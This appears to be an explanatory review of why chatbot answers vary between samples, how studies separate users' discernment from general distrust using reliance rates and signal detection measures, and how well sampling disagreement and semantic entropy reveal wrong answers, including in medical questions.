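# Does teaching users that AI answers vary reduce reliance on wrong answers?

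## What does it mean that a chatbot's answers are stochastic?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use such models to answer questions that people type. About half of US adults now use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A chatbot's answers are *stochastic*, meaning that they depend partly on chance, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. A *sample* is one answer from a model to a given question.

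A chat window normally shows only one of the many answers a model could have given. Several research groups have tried to make users aware that answers vary, hoping they would catch more of the wrong ones. Users might instead come to distrust right and wrong answers alike. To judge the experiments, a reader needs to know where the variation comes from and roughly how much there is.

### From a prompt to an answer

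Software first splits the user's question (the *prompt*) into *tokens*, the words, word parts and punctuation marks that a model can process. Models differ in where they split words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then uses the whole sequence to calculate, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) give the example of "once upon a" in *The Files Are in the Computer*, a guide to these systems for lawyers. A model with fairy tales in its training data would probably give "time" the highest probability.

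A separate procedure, the sampler, then picks one token from the model's list and adds it to the end of the text. The model computes a new list for the longer text, and the process repeats. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) explains for lay readers that this loop runs until the sampler draws a stop token, which marks the end of the answer. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's notation, the model is a function *f* from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, and the sampler is a function *g* from that distribution to a single token. Nearly all of the randomness comes from *g*. Two people who send identical text to the same model get the same probabilities for the first token but can still get different tokens.

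A setting called *temperature* controls how widely the sampler spreads its choices. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, these become about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at temperature 2. At temperature zero the sampler always picks the most probable token, a method engineers call greedy decoding.

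Answers can still vary at a low temperature, because a single answer takes many draws. Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of missing the most likely token. Over an answer of 200 tokens, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so an unusual word early on can change the rest of the answer. Most misses change only the phrasing, but some replace a "yes" with a "no".

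Commercial servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should in principle give the same text every time. The servers process many people's requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add rounded numbers. The resulting tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

### How much the answers differ

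*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) shows ten answers that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave to the same family puzzle at temperature 1. The puzzle asks which of three girls from different families has an older brother. Keira has a brother and is the eldest child in her family. Clarissa has a brother and Olive has a sister, and each is the youngest in her family. The correct answer is Clarissa. Two of the ten answers named her immediately, and two more started with Keira but reached Clarissa after further reasoning. Five settled on Keira, and one concluded that none of the girls had an older brother. A user who saw only one answer could not have known about the other nine.

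Recent models give consistent answers more often, at least on practical advice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five models 270 questions about online security and privacy, ten times each. All ten answers were consistent for 97.4% of the questions with Llama 4, 97.0% with GPT 5.5, 94.4% with Gemini 3.1, 92.2% with Claude 4.7 and 89.6% with Qwen 3. The exceptions can be hard to spot. Asked whether HTTPS (the protocol for encrypted web pages) makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 once said that it guarantees both encryption and validation of the domain, and another time said that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored 9 or above for quality.

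Agreement was lower in a test on scientific claims. Mesut Cicek, a marketing professor, and his colleagues took hypotheses from scientific papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each one was true. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that ChatGPT was consistently right about only 73% of the statements, and that for several it answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

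Answers to health questions vary similarly, though this example comes from an older model. *Performance of ChatGPT-4 as an Auxiliary Tool* asked the model 30 questions about orthodontic radiology, the use of X-rays in straightening teeth, 30 times each. An expert gave all 30 answers the same grade for half of the questions, and grades that varied for the other half. Four questions got a wrong answer every time, so asking them again would not have revealed the errors.

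How much a chatbot's answers vary depends on the model, the subject and how strictly the researchers define a consistent answer, so no single rate applies to all chatbots.

### Wording and model versions

Two people can get different answers because of random sampling, but also because they word their questions differently. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) tested the two effects separately with 70 multiple-choice questions. Scores differed between phrasings of the prompt, with no systematic pattern, but moved only slightly when the researchers ran one identical prompt ten times. The small change in scores doesn't show that a user with a single question would get a consistent answer, because a total over 70 questions stays level if as many answers change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

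The prompt also contains the earlier messages in the conversation, including the chatbot's own answers. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a typical reversal, "I apologize for any confusion, but the correct answer is b) Mac", which followed a contradictory answer in the same chat. By then the prompt included the first answer and whatever the student wrote in reply, so the reversal is not a second sample for the same question. To get a fresh sample, a person has to open a new chat and type the same words. Even then, a stored note about the user or new web search results can change the prompt without the user noticing.

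Companies also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think* (NEIGRIHMS Library, 2026) reports that Cicek's team found ChatGPT right 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% of the time when they repeated their test in 2025. Someone who asks the same question a year later may get a different answer because the model has changed rather than by chance.

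In daily use these causes occur together, and even specialists struggle to separate them. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, one of whom complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". The experiments on users mostly concern random sampling, and a person who learns about sampling may still misread a change caused by their own rephrasing.

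### What users see and what they know

Users see little of this in the chat window. As Lincroft and colleagues observe, it presents a reply as one block of finished text, although the model ran again for every token. The interface doesn't show the probabilities from each step, so users can't tell a sentence that depended on a choice between almost equally likely tokens from one that would have come out the same a hundred times. Swoopes and colleagues suspect that people who see a single, definitive-looking answer will assume that the model has one answer to each question and is highly certain of it.

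In a privacy study, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) asked 19 ChatGPT users how the program produced its replies. Four treated it as a kind of magic. Eight pictured a "super searcher" that looks up keywords on the internet or in a database and combines what it finds. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a model that generates each word in sequence with an element of chance. Only the last description gives a person a clear reason to expect a different answer on a second try.

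Larger and more recent surveys have found similar results. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed an August 2025 poll of 2,301 US adults. Only 28% chose the correct description, that a chatbot guesses which words should come next, while 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Regular users answered similarly, with 27% choosing the correct description and 44% the database. About half of the respondents knew that these systems can make things up.

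Some students do somewhat better. When the students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) explained why chatbots make errors, over 40% of their comments about text generation mentioned that it is probabilistic. In *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026) gave 6,746 new students a multiple-choice test and found average scores of 63% at Auburn University and 54% at James Madison University. The test came from *GLAT* (2024), whose list of 25 concepts includes invented facts, knowledge cutoffs and privacy, but not that the same question can get different answers when repeated. A student could therefore know the listed material well and still be unaware that answers vary.

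None of these studies directly measured whether people know that the same prompt can produce different answers. The nearest substitute is the 28% in Mishra's analysis, which could be too low or too high. Some people who believe in the database will have noticed that answers vary. Others who know about next-word prediction may suppose that the program always picks the likeliest word and so always produces the same text. Teachers evidently encounter this mistake, since AI for Education's *GenAI Misconceptions* lists "The same prompt always gives the same answer" among the beliefs to correct, but how common it is remains unknown.

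### The hypothesis and the terms

The experiments test the hypothesis that people who know a chatbot's answers vary will treat a single answer as one of many possible answers and check it before acting on it. They might ask again in a new chat or look the matter up elsewhere.

Specialists already do roughly this. The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed often drew five to ten samples to get a sense of how a model behaves, and one had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because these people evaluate models for a living and their habits may come more from the job than from knowing that answers vary. A lay user with a question about a rash or a tax form would have to remember the lesson at the right moment, think the check worth the trouble, and recognize which of two conflicting answers is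 better.

Researchers have tried to bring this about in several ways:

- An *AI literacy intervention* is a lesson, text, video or exercise about how AI works. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), for example, one group received an explanation of the mechanism and then a quiz, with a question on how a model selects the next word.
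- A notice appears beside the answer itself. Many chatbots already carry a line saying that they can make mistakes. A *variability disclosure* is more specific, for instance "Asking again may produce a different answer."
- A *multiple-sample display* puts several answers from one model on the screen together, as Swoopes and colleagues did with their ten replies to the family puzzle.

Comparing the results requires distinguishing reliance from trust. *Reliance* is the observable behaviour of acting on an AI's answer or adopting it. *Trust* is a person's stated belief that the AI is dependable, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Someone may rate a chatbot as untrustworthy and still copy its answer because no better source is at hand.

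People can rely on a chatbot too much or too little. Suppose a person who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with it. The correct answer is no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. If the chatbot's answer is yes and the person takes both drugs, that is *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong answer. If the chatbot's answer is no and the person dismisses it, that is *underreliance*, which means rejecting a right answer. *Discernment* is the ability to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. A lesson that made this person suspicious of every answer would protect them from the wrong answer but also lead them to dismiss the right one.

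## How can a study tell better judgement from lower trust?

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, get the wrong answer, and 60 of them accept it. Of 100 similar people who have just had a lesson on how chatbots work, only 47 accept it. The lesson may have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, or it may only have made them doubt every answer. We can't tell which from these figures, because the chatbot gave everyone the wrong answer.

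Researchers have paid more attention to whether people accept wrong answers than to whether they reject right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice. Thirteen reported a measure of overreliance and only eight a measure of underreliance, although some of the others captured underreliance in a different form. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study by Bo and colleagues in which measuring both made a difference. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people logic and estimation problems with help from a language model, and tested three remedies for overreliance, including a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. Each remedy reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally got no better at relying on the model when they should.

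### Counting both kinds of error

The simplest measures are two rates:

- overreliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown
- underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers shown

A person who accepts every AI answer has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of 0%, and these figures are reversed for a person who rejects every answer.

How often people agree with the AI overall is much less informative. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions and a person who follows it on seven. The person's final score could range from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven answers they follow. The final score is ambiguous too. In another of their invented examples, two interventions both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, but one does it by cutting acceptance of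 the AI's advice from 50% to 30%, and the other by raising it to 90%.

A person may also accept an answer because they already believed it, and then their acceptance reveals little about how they judge advice. To exclude such cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask participants for their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Only cases where the two answers differ count towards their two measures:

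- *relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right
- *relative self-reliance* (RSR) = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong

Many studies instead report a *switch fraction*, the share of people who adopted the AI's answer out of those who first disagreed with it. In a two-option task, the switch fraction is the RAIR for right advice and 1 − RSR for wrong advice. A single switch fraction for all advice mixes the two.

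Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Highlighting raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, while RSR went from 72% to 69%, a drop small enough to be chance. People without highlighting mostly kept their own answer whatever the AI's verdict was. They switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it was right and 28% of the cases where it was wrong. These similar rates suggest that they could not recognize wrong advice, although the researchers took the 72% as a sign that they could.

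### Separating discernment from caution

Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, turns this comparison into two numbers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. Imagine that a user finds each answer more or less convincing and accepts those above some cut-off. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, and so measures discernment. *Response bias*, written c, is the position of the cut-off, and so measures caution. If *H* is the share of right answers that people accept and *F* the share of wrong answers that they accept, then

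d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means people accept right and wrong answers equally often. A positive c means they lean towards rejecting advice, and a negative c means they lean towards accepting it.

The next table continues the warfarin example with invented figures for people who got the right answer.

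| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 80% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Lesson that only adds caution | 70% | 47% | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Lesson that improves discernment | 80% | 47% | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The lesson that only adds caution lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 13 points and of right answers by 10. People haven't become better at telling the two apart, since d′ hasn't changed. They have become stricter about which answers they accept, and the three-point difference arises because a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones fell between the old cut-off and the new one.

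Measured values of d′ can be low. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. In the hotel-review experiment, the group averages give a d′ of roughly 0.04 without highlighting and 0.2 with it. This suggests that highlighting helped people tell right advice from wrong advice slightly better, though the difference is uncertain.

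Each participant usually sees only a few wrong answers, and some will accept none or all of them, which makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a design paper for a commercial test of AI skills, avoids this with a standard correction that adds a half to the number of answers accepted and one to the number shown. The paper counts a caught error as a "hit", so its c has the opposite sign to the c used here.

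Researchers can also test directly whether an intervention changes acceptance of right and wrong answers by different amounts. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested this for explanations that accompanied AI advice. The explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain as better discernment, since accepting more advice of both kinds is enough to raise that share when most of the advice is right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, as one would expect if people had only become more willing to follow the AI.

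### What rejecting an answer does to accuracy

Users care mainly about whether they end up with the right answer, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong and what they do after rejecting its answer. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, and let *Ar* and *Aw* be the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. After rejecting a right answer, a person still ends up right with probability *qr*, perhaps because a pharmacist confirms it. After rejecting a wrong answer, they end up right with probability *qw*. Their overall accuracy is then

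accuracy = (1 − *e*) × [*Ar* + (1 − *Ar*) × *qr*] + *e* × (1 − *Aw*) × *qw*

Now suppose an intervention lowers acceptance of right answers by *Dr* and acceptance of wrong answers by *Dw*, and changes nothing else. Subtracting the old accuracy from the new gives

change in accuracy = *e* × *Dw* × *qw* − (1 − *e*) × *Dr* × (1 − *qr*)

The first part counts wrong answers that people newly reject and replace with right ones. The second counts right answers that they newly reject and replace with wrong ones.

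Suppose a lesson lowers acceptance of both wrong and right answers by 10 percentage points (*Dw* = *Dr* = 0.1), and people are right half of the time after rejecting an answer. If the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 answers include 100 wrong ones and 900 right ones. People newly reject 10 wrong answers and correct five of them. They also newly reject 90 right answers and get 45 wrong, so accuracy falls by 4 percentage points. If the chatbot is wrong half of the time, people newly reject 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones. They correct 25 and get 25 wrong, so accuracy does not change.

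In a yes-or-no task the loss is larger, because rejecting a right answer always leaves the person wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when people can't tell right advice from wrong, each one-point fall in acceptance lowers their accuracy by 2 × (AI accuracy) − 1 points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a 10-point fall in acceptance lowers accuracy by 8 points. The loss shrinks to zero as the AI's accuracy approaches 50%.

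An experiment in which half the answers are wrong can therefore make an intervention that only lowers trust look beneficial. The cautious lesson in the table, with its falls of 13 and 10 points, would raise accuracy by 0.75 points in such an experiment (again with both *q* at 0.5). With a chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy by almost 4 points.

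Such experiments are fairly common. The AI in the hotel-review study was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose eight reviews it had classified correctly and eight it had got wrong. Half of the advice was also wrong in an experiment on AI lessons in Estonian schools. The extra errors make overreliance easier to measure, since 16 reviews at the AI's real error rate would have included only about two mistakes. If researchers report acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, a reader can put a realistic *e* into the formula. The correction is only approximate, because people who see many errors may become warier than they would be with a real chatbot.

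The formula also gives the break-even point. With an error rate of 10% and both values of *q* at 0.5, acceptance of wrong answers has to fall nine times as much as acceptance of right ones. A lesson that lowered acceptance of right answers by 5 points would need to lower acceptance of wrong answers by 45 points to break even.

Whether relying less on the chatbot improves accuracy depends largely on what people do instead of accepting its answer. If *Dw* equals *Dr* and *qw* equals *qr*, accuracy rises only when *q* is greater than 1 − *e*, that is, when people's alternative is right more often than the chatbot. Calling a pharmacist might meet that condition, but guessing would not. Schemmer and colleagues make the related point that if an AI's errors show no recognizable pattern, so that people can't detect them, people do best to follow the AI every time when it is more accurate than they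 are. A lesson about random sampling doesn't make a wrong answer look any different, so it is most likely to help by getting people to check. Checking may raise *q*, a benefit the formula leaves out because it holds *q* fixed.

Underreliance can do more damage than overreliance even without any lesson. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, the AI was right and the person disagreed in 21% of cases. People stuck to their wrong answer in about two thirds of those cases, or about 14% of all decisions. They abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one in fewer than 3%. Chatbot users may be less stubborn, since many ask a question because they have no answer of their own.

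### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which is hard to defend for health questions. Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 people with worrying symptoms to stay at home, and 100 of them need emergency care. If acceptance falls by 10 points for right and wrong advice alike, with both *q* at 0.5 as before, five more of those 100 go to hospital and 45 other people make needless visits. Accuracy falls by 4 points, but anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than nine times as bad as a needless visit should welcome the change.

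To include such judgements, multiply the gains in the formula by the harm that each corrected answer prevents, and the losses by the harm that each new mistake causes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives an equivalent rule for a single decision. A person should treat an answer as wrong if what they notice about it is at least β times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one, where

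β = (share of answers that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (cost of doubting a right answer ÷ cost of missing a wrong one)

The loss from each kind of error includes the benefit the person would have had from deciding correctly. If 90% of answers are right and both errors are equally bad, β is 9, so a mild oddity in an answer isn't enough reason to reject it. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, β falls to 1 and much weaker suspicion is enough.

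However, general distrust of health advice can be dangerous. Someone with chest pain who distrusts a chatbot may ignore its correct advice to call an ambulance. A study of health advice should therefore report responses to advice to seek care separately from responses to advice to stay at home.

### Questionnaires, forced choices and single sessions

Trust questionnaires do not measure reliance well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the AI's advice. In the hotel-review study, trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.5 and 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although one group adopted correct advice noticeably more often. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also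 rely on AI to save time or effort, whatever they think of it.

Users may trust AI less but rely on its wrong answers just as much. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. When reliance does fall with trust, overreliance on wrong answers can give way to underreliance on correct ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found more overreliance when trust was high and more underreliance when it was low.

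Stated intentions have a similar weakness, because a person who has just had a lesson on chatbot errors will readily agree that they should check answers and may still not do it. Records of whether people opened a source or changed their answer are better evidence. Blanchard and colleagues add that researchers should distinguish trying to check from checking successfully, because someone can look an answer up and still miss the error.

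Most experiments also make participants choose an answer, typically from a few fixed options. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. Someone asking a chatbot about a rash rarely has an answer already, and can also wait a day, ask a friend or see a doctor. Without those options, an experiment's design fixes *qw* and *qr*, so the experiment can't show whether a lesson leads people to better sources. A chatbot's reply may also be partly right, and researchers then have to decide whether a person who followed half of it relied on it correctly.

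The stakes are usually low as well. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision. Most of the 22 reviewed experiments used online crowd workers, often on tasks that had little to do with their own lives, and seven used a simulated AI.

Most of this research measures reliance in a single session. People tested straight after a lesson still remember it and can guess what the researchers hope to see. To find out whether the effect lasts, researchers would have to test the same people weeks later, without a reminder, on a mix of right and wrong answers.

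## When does variation between answers reveal a mistake?

Someone who has learned that a chatbot's answers vary may ask a question twice and compare the replies. The comparison can expose a mistake only if the replies differ. A *variable error* is a wrong answer that the model gives on some tries but not on others. A *stable error* is a wrong answer that it gives every time, as ChatGPT-4 did on four of the 30 orthodontic questions. Repeating a question therefore helps more when a larger share of the model's errors are variable.

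### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It is always right on 850 of them, always wrong on 50, and right half the time on the other 100. If each question is asked once, 90% of the answers are right. Of the 100 wrong answers, 50 are stable errors and 50 are variable ones.

A user now draws a second sample for every question. The two samples disagree on about 50 questions, all among the 100 uncertain ones. The first answer was wrong in 25 of these cases and right in the other 25, so the second sample has exposed 25 of the 100 wrong first answers. Another 25 variable errors go unnoticed because the second sample repeats them.

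Ten samples would expose nearly all 50 variable errors, because the chance that nine further samples all repeat a given variable error is 0.5⁹, or 0.2%. No number of samples would expose the 50 stable errors, which repeat every time.

Disagreement between two samples shows the user which answers are worth checking, but not which of the two is right. Switching to the second answer whenever they differ would correct 25 mistakes and introduce 25 new ones. A user with time to look up 50 answers in a reliable source will find about five errors by picking answers at random, but 25 by picking the 50 where the samples differ. There is some evidence that people can use such differences. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) found that blind and low-vision users spotted more unreliable claims when they saw several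 versions of a description.

Agreement between samples is only weak evidence that an answer is right. When all ten samples agree, the answer is right in about 850 of 900 cases, or 94%, compared with 90% for a single answer. A user who treats ten matching answers as confirmation will still accept all 50 answers that are wrong every time.

### Voting and semantic entropy

For years, engineers have sampled a model's answers repeatedly to improve them or to flag doubtful ones. In the simplest method, *self-consistency voting*, software sends the same prompt several times, extracts the final answer from each reply and returns the most common one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) credits this method to a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. The method relies on the assumption that a model's answers will vary when it is uncertain, so that agreement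 is a sign of correctness.

Voting amplifies whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority of nine samples is right about 90% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 10% of the time. Voting has no effect on a stable error. In the 1,000-question example, it wouldn't raise accuracy, because the model has no tendency towards the right answer on the 100 uncertain questions.

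A vote also hides the disagreement from the user. *Semantic entropy* turns it into a score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed the method for answers in ordinary sentences, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ in wording but not in meaning. It works as follows:

1. Software draws several samples for one question. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used ten.
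2. A language model compares the samples and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates the share of samples in each group, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on.
4. It combines the shares into one number:

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

This is the simpler of two versions. The other also uses the probabilities the model assigned to each token and performs about equally well.

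In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which acts on a mutated protein called KRAS G12C. The model sometimes answered "G12C" and sometimes, wrongly, "G12D". If seven of ten samples were "G12C" and three were "G12D", the entropy would be −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed, 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers, and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. It would also be 0.61 if seven samples were "G12D" and three were "G12C", because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

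Researchers usually judge such a score by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets. A score with an AUROC in this range can still miss many errors. In the 1,000-question example, flagging every question on which ten samples disagree gives an AUROC of about 0.72 but misses half of the errors.

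Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. They warned that it does not help when a model has learned a falsehood from its training data. The method can also raise false alarms. For example, a model asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the software counted these as different meanings. A person comparing two long replies also has to judge whether they differ in meaning, but without software.

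### Errors that repeat

A later paper, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested semantic entropy separately on stable and variable errors, using four open models and two sets of trivia and science questions. For each question a model had got wrong, the researchers drew 15 more samples and counted the error as stable, or "self-consistent", if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.82 to 0.92 for variable errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for stable ones. It can fall below chance because a stable error has almost no entropy, while some right answers vary a little.

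Popular misconceptions are a likely source of stable errors, since a model can learn a false belief from the many people who have written it down. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of such beliefs. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average, but entropy distinguished them from right answers only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.58). The same may well be true for folk beliefs about health, though these were not tested separately.

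A model can often be wrong even when all its samples agree. In *Semantic Energy* (2025), the small open model Qwen3-8B was right on 75% of the trivia questions for which all its samples agreed, and on only 56% of such questions in a second set. Althoubi cites a similar result by Ding (2026) for a larger model, GPT-4.1, which was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is rough because Ding's data came from students' separate runs and nobody had logged the exact model versions.

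### Medical questions

Software could use disagreement as a safety filter and withhold a model's most variable answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on four small open models. On trivia, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88. Ministral 8B's was 0.82, but when that model answered biomedical questions, more than 15% of the answers left after filtering were wrong unless the filter withheld nearly everything.

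Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, tested a larger model, GPT-4o, on 1,644 questions from British specialist exams in obstetrics and gynaecology, drawing ten samples for each question. GPT-4o was right about half of the time, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76. At a lower temperature the AUROC fell to 0.71, as one would expect if the samples had less room to differ.

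Three specialists then checked the answers to 105 of the questions. When the software found the same meaning in all ten samples, the answer was right about 90% of the time. When it found two meanings, the more common one was right only 11% of the time. This suggests that disagreement is a strong warning, but the sample was small and the software grouped the answers without mistakes for only 30% of the questions.

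How well variation reveals a mistake also depends on the model and the medical specialty. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions. Semantic entropy was the best overall of the methods they tried, but its reliability varied with the specialty and the type of question. It separated right from wrong answers best for Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the ten models and one of the least accurate.

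Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. They gave four models 94 diagnostic cases, 20 times each. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.76 for GPT-5, the two most accurate models, but 0.67 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For GPT-4o, the least accurate, it was 0.58, which could be chance. With so few cases, these estimates are imprecise, and the gap between the top two models means little. Voting raised Claude's accuracy from 49% to 55% and made no clear difference to the other three.

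A consistent model can still be inaccurate. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* reports that when several models read electrocardiograms repeatedly, the most consistent model was the least accurate, and the most accurate was the least consistent. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that agreement between sampled answers overstated the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 and of Gemini and DeepSeek models on a test of clinical reasoning, and overstated the accuracy of smaller models even more.

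These medical studies used exam questions and specialist cases, which include the relevant clinical facts. They don't show how often a chatbot's answers would disagree on a question worded as a patient might type it.

### How consistent are current models?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam above them. Each model answered each question six times. The questions came in groups of four that tested the same skill with different details.

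The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which required four right answers to each of the four questions in a group. Most of that drop comes from grouping the questions. Requiring four right answers to just one question lowered the average only from 96.9% to 95.5%.

The published rates also allow an estimate of how many errors persist when a question is repeated. If a model is hardly more likely to be right at least once in four tries than on a single try, its errors rarely go away when someone asks again. The last column of the table is calculated from the rates in the second and third columns and counts occasional refusals and other failures to answer as wrong.

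| Model and reasoning effort | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Wrong first answers followed by three more wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, very high | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, very high | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 71% |
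| GPT-6 Luna, very high | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 52% |

The models not listed here fall between 56% and 71% in the last column at their highest settings. So for most current models, more than half of the wrong first answers would be followed by three more wrong ones. These later answers may differ from the first, which could alert a user to the mistake, so the percentages are upper limits on the share of errors that four samples would leave hidden.

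Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. Everyday questions, such as a text-only question about a medicine, may produce a different mix of errors that repeat across answers and errors that vary.

### What changes as models improve

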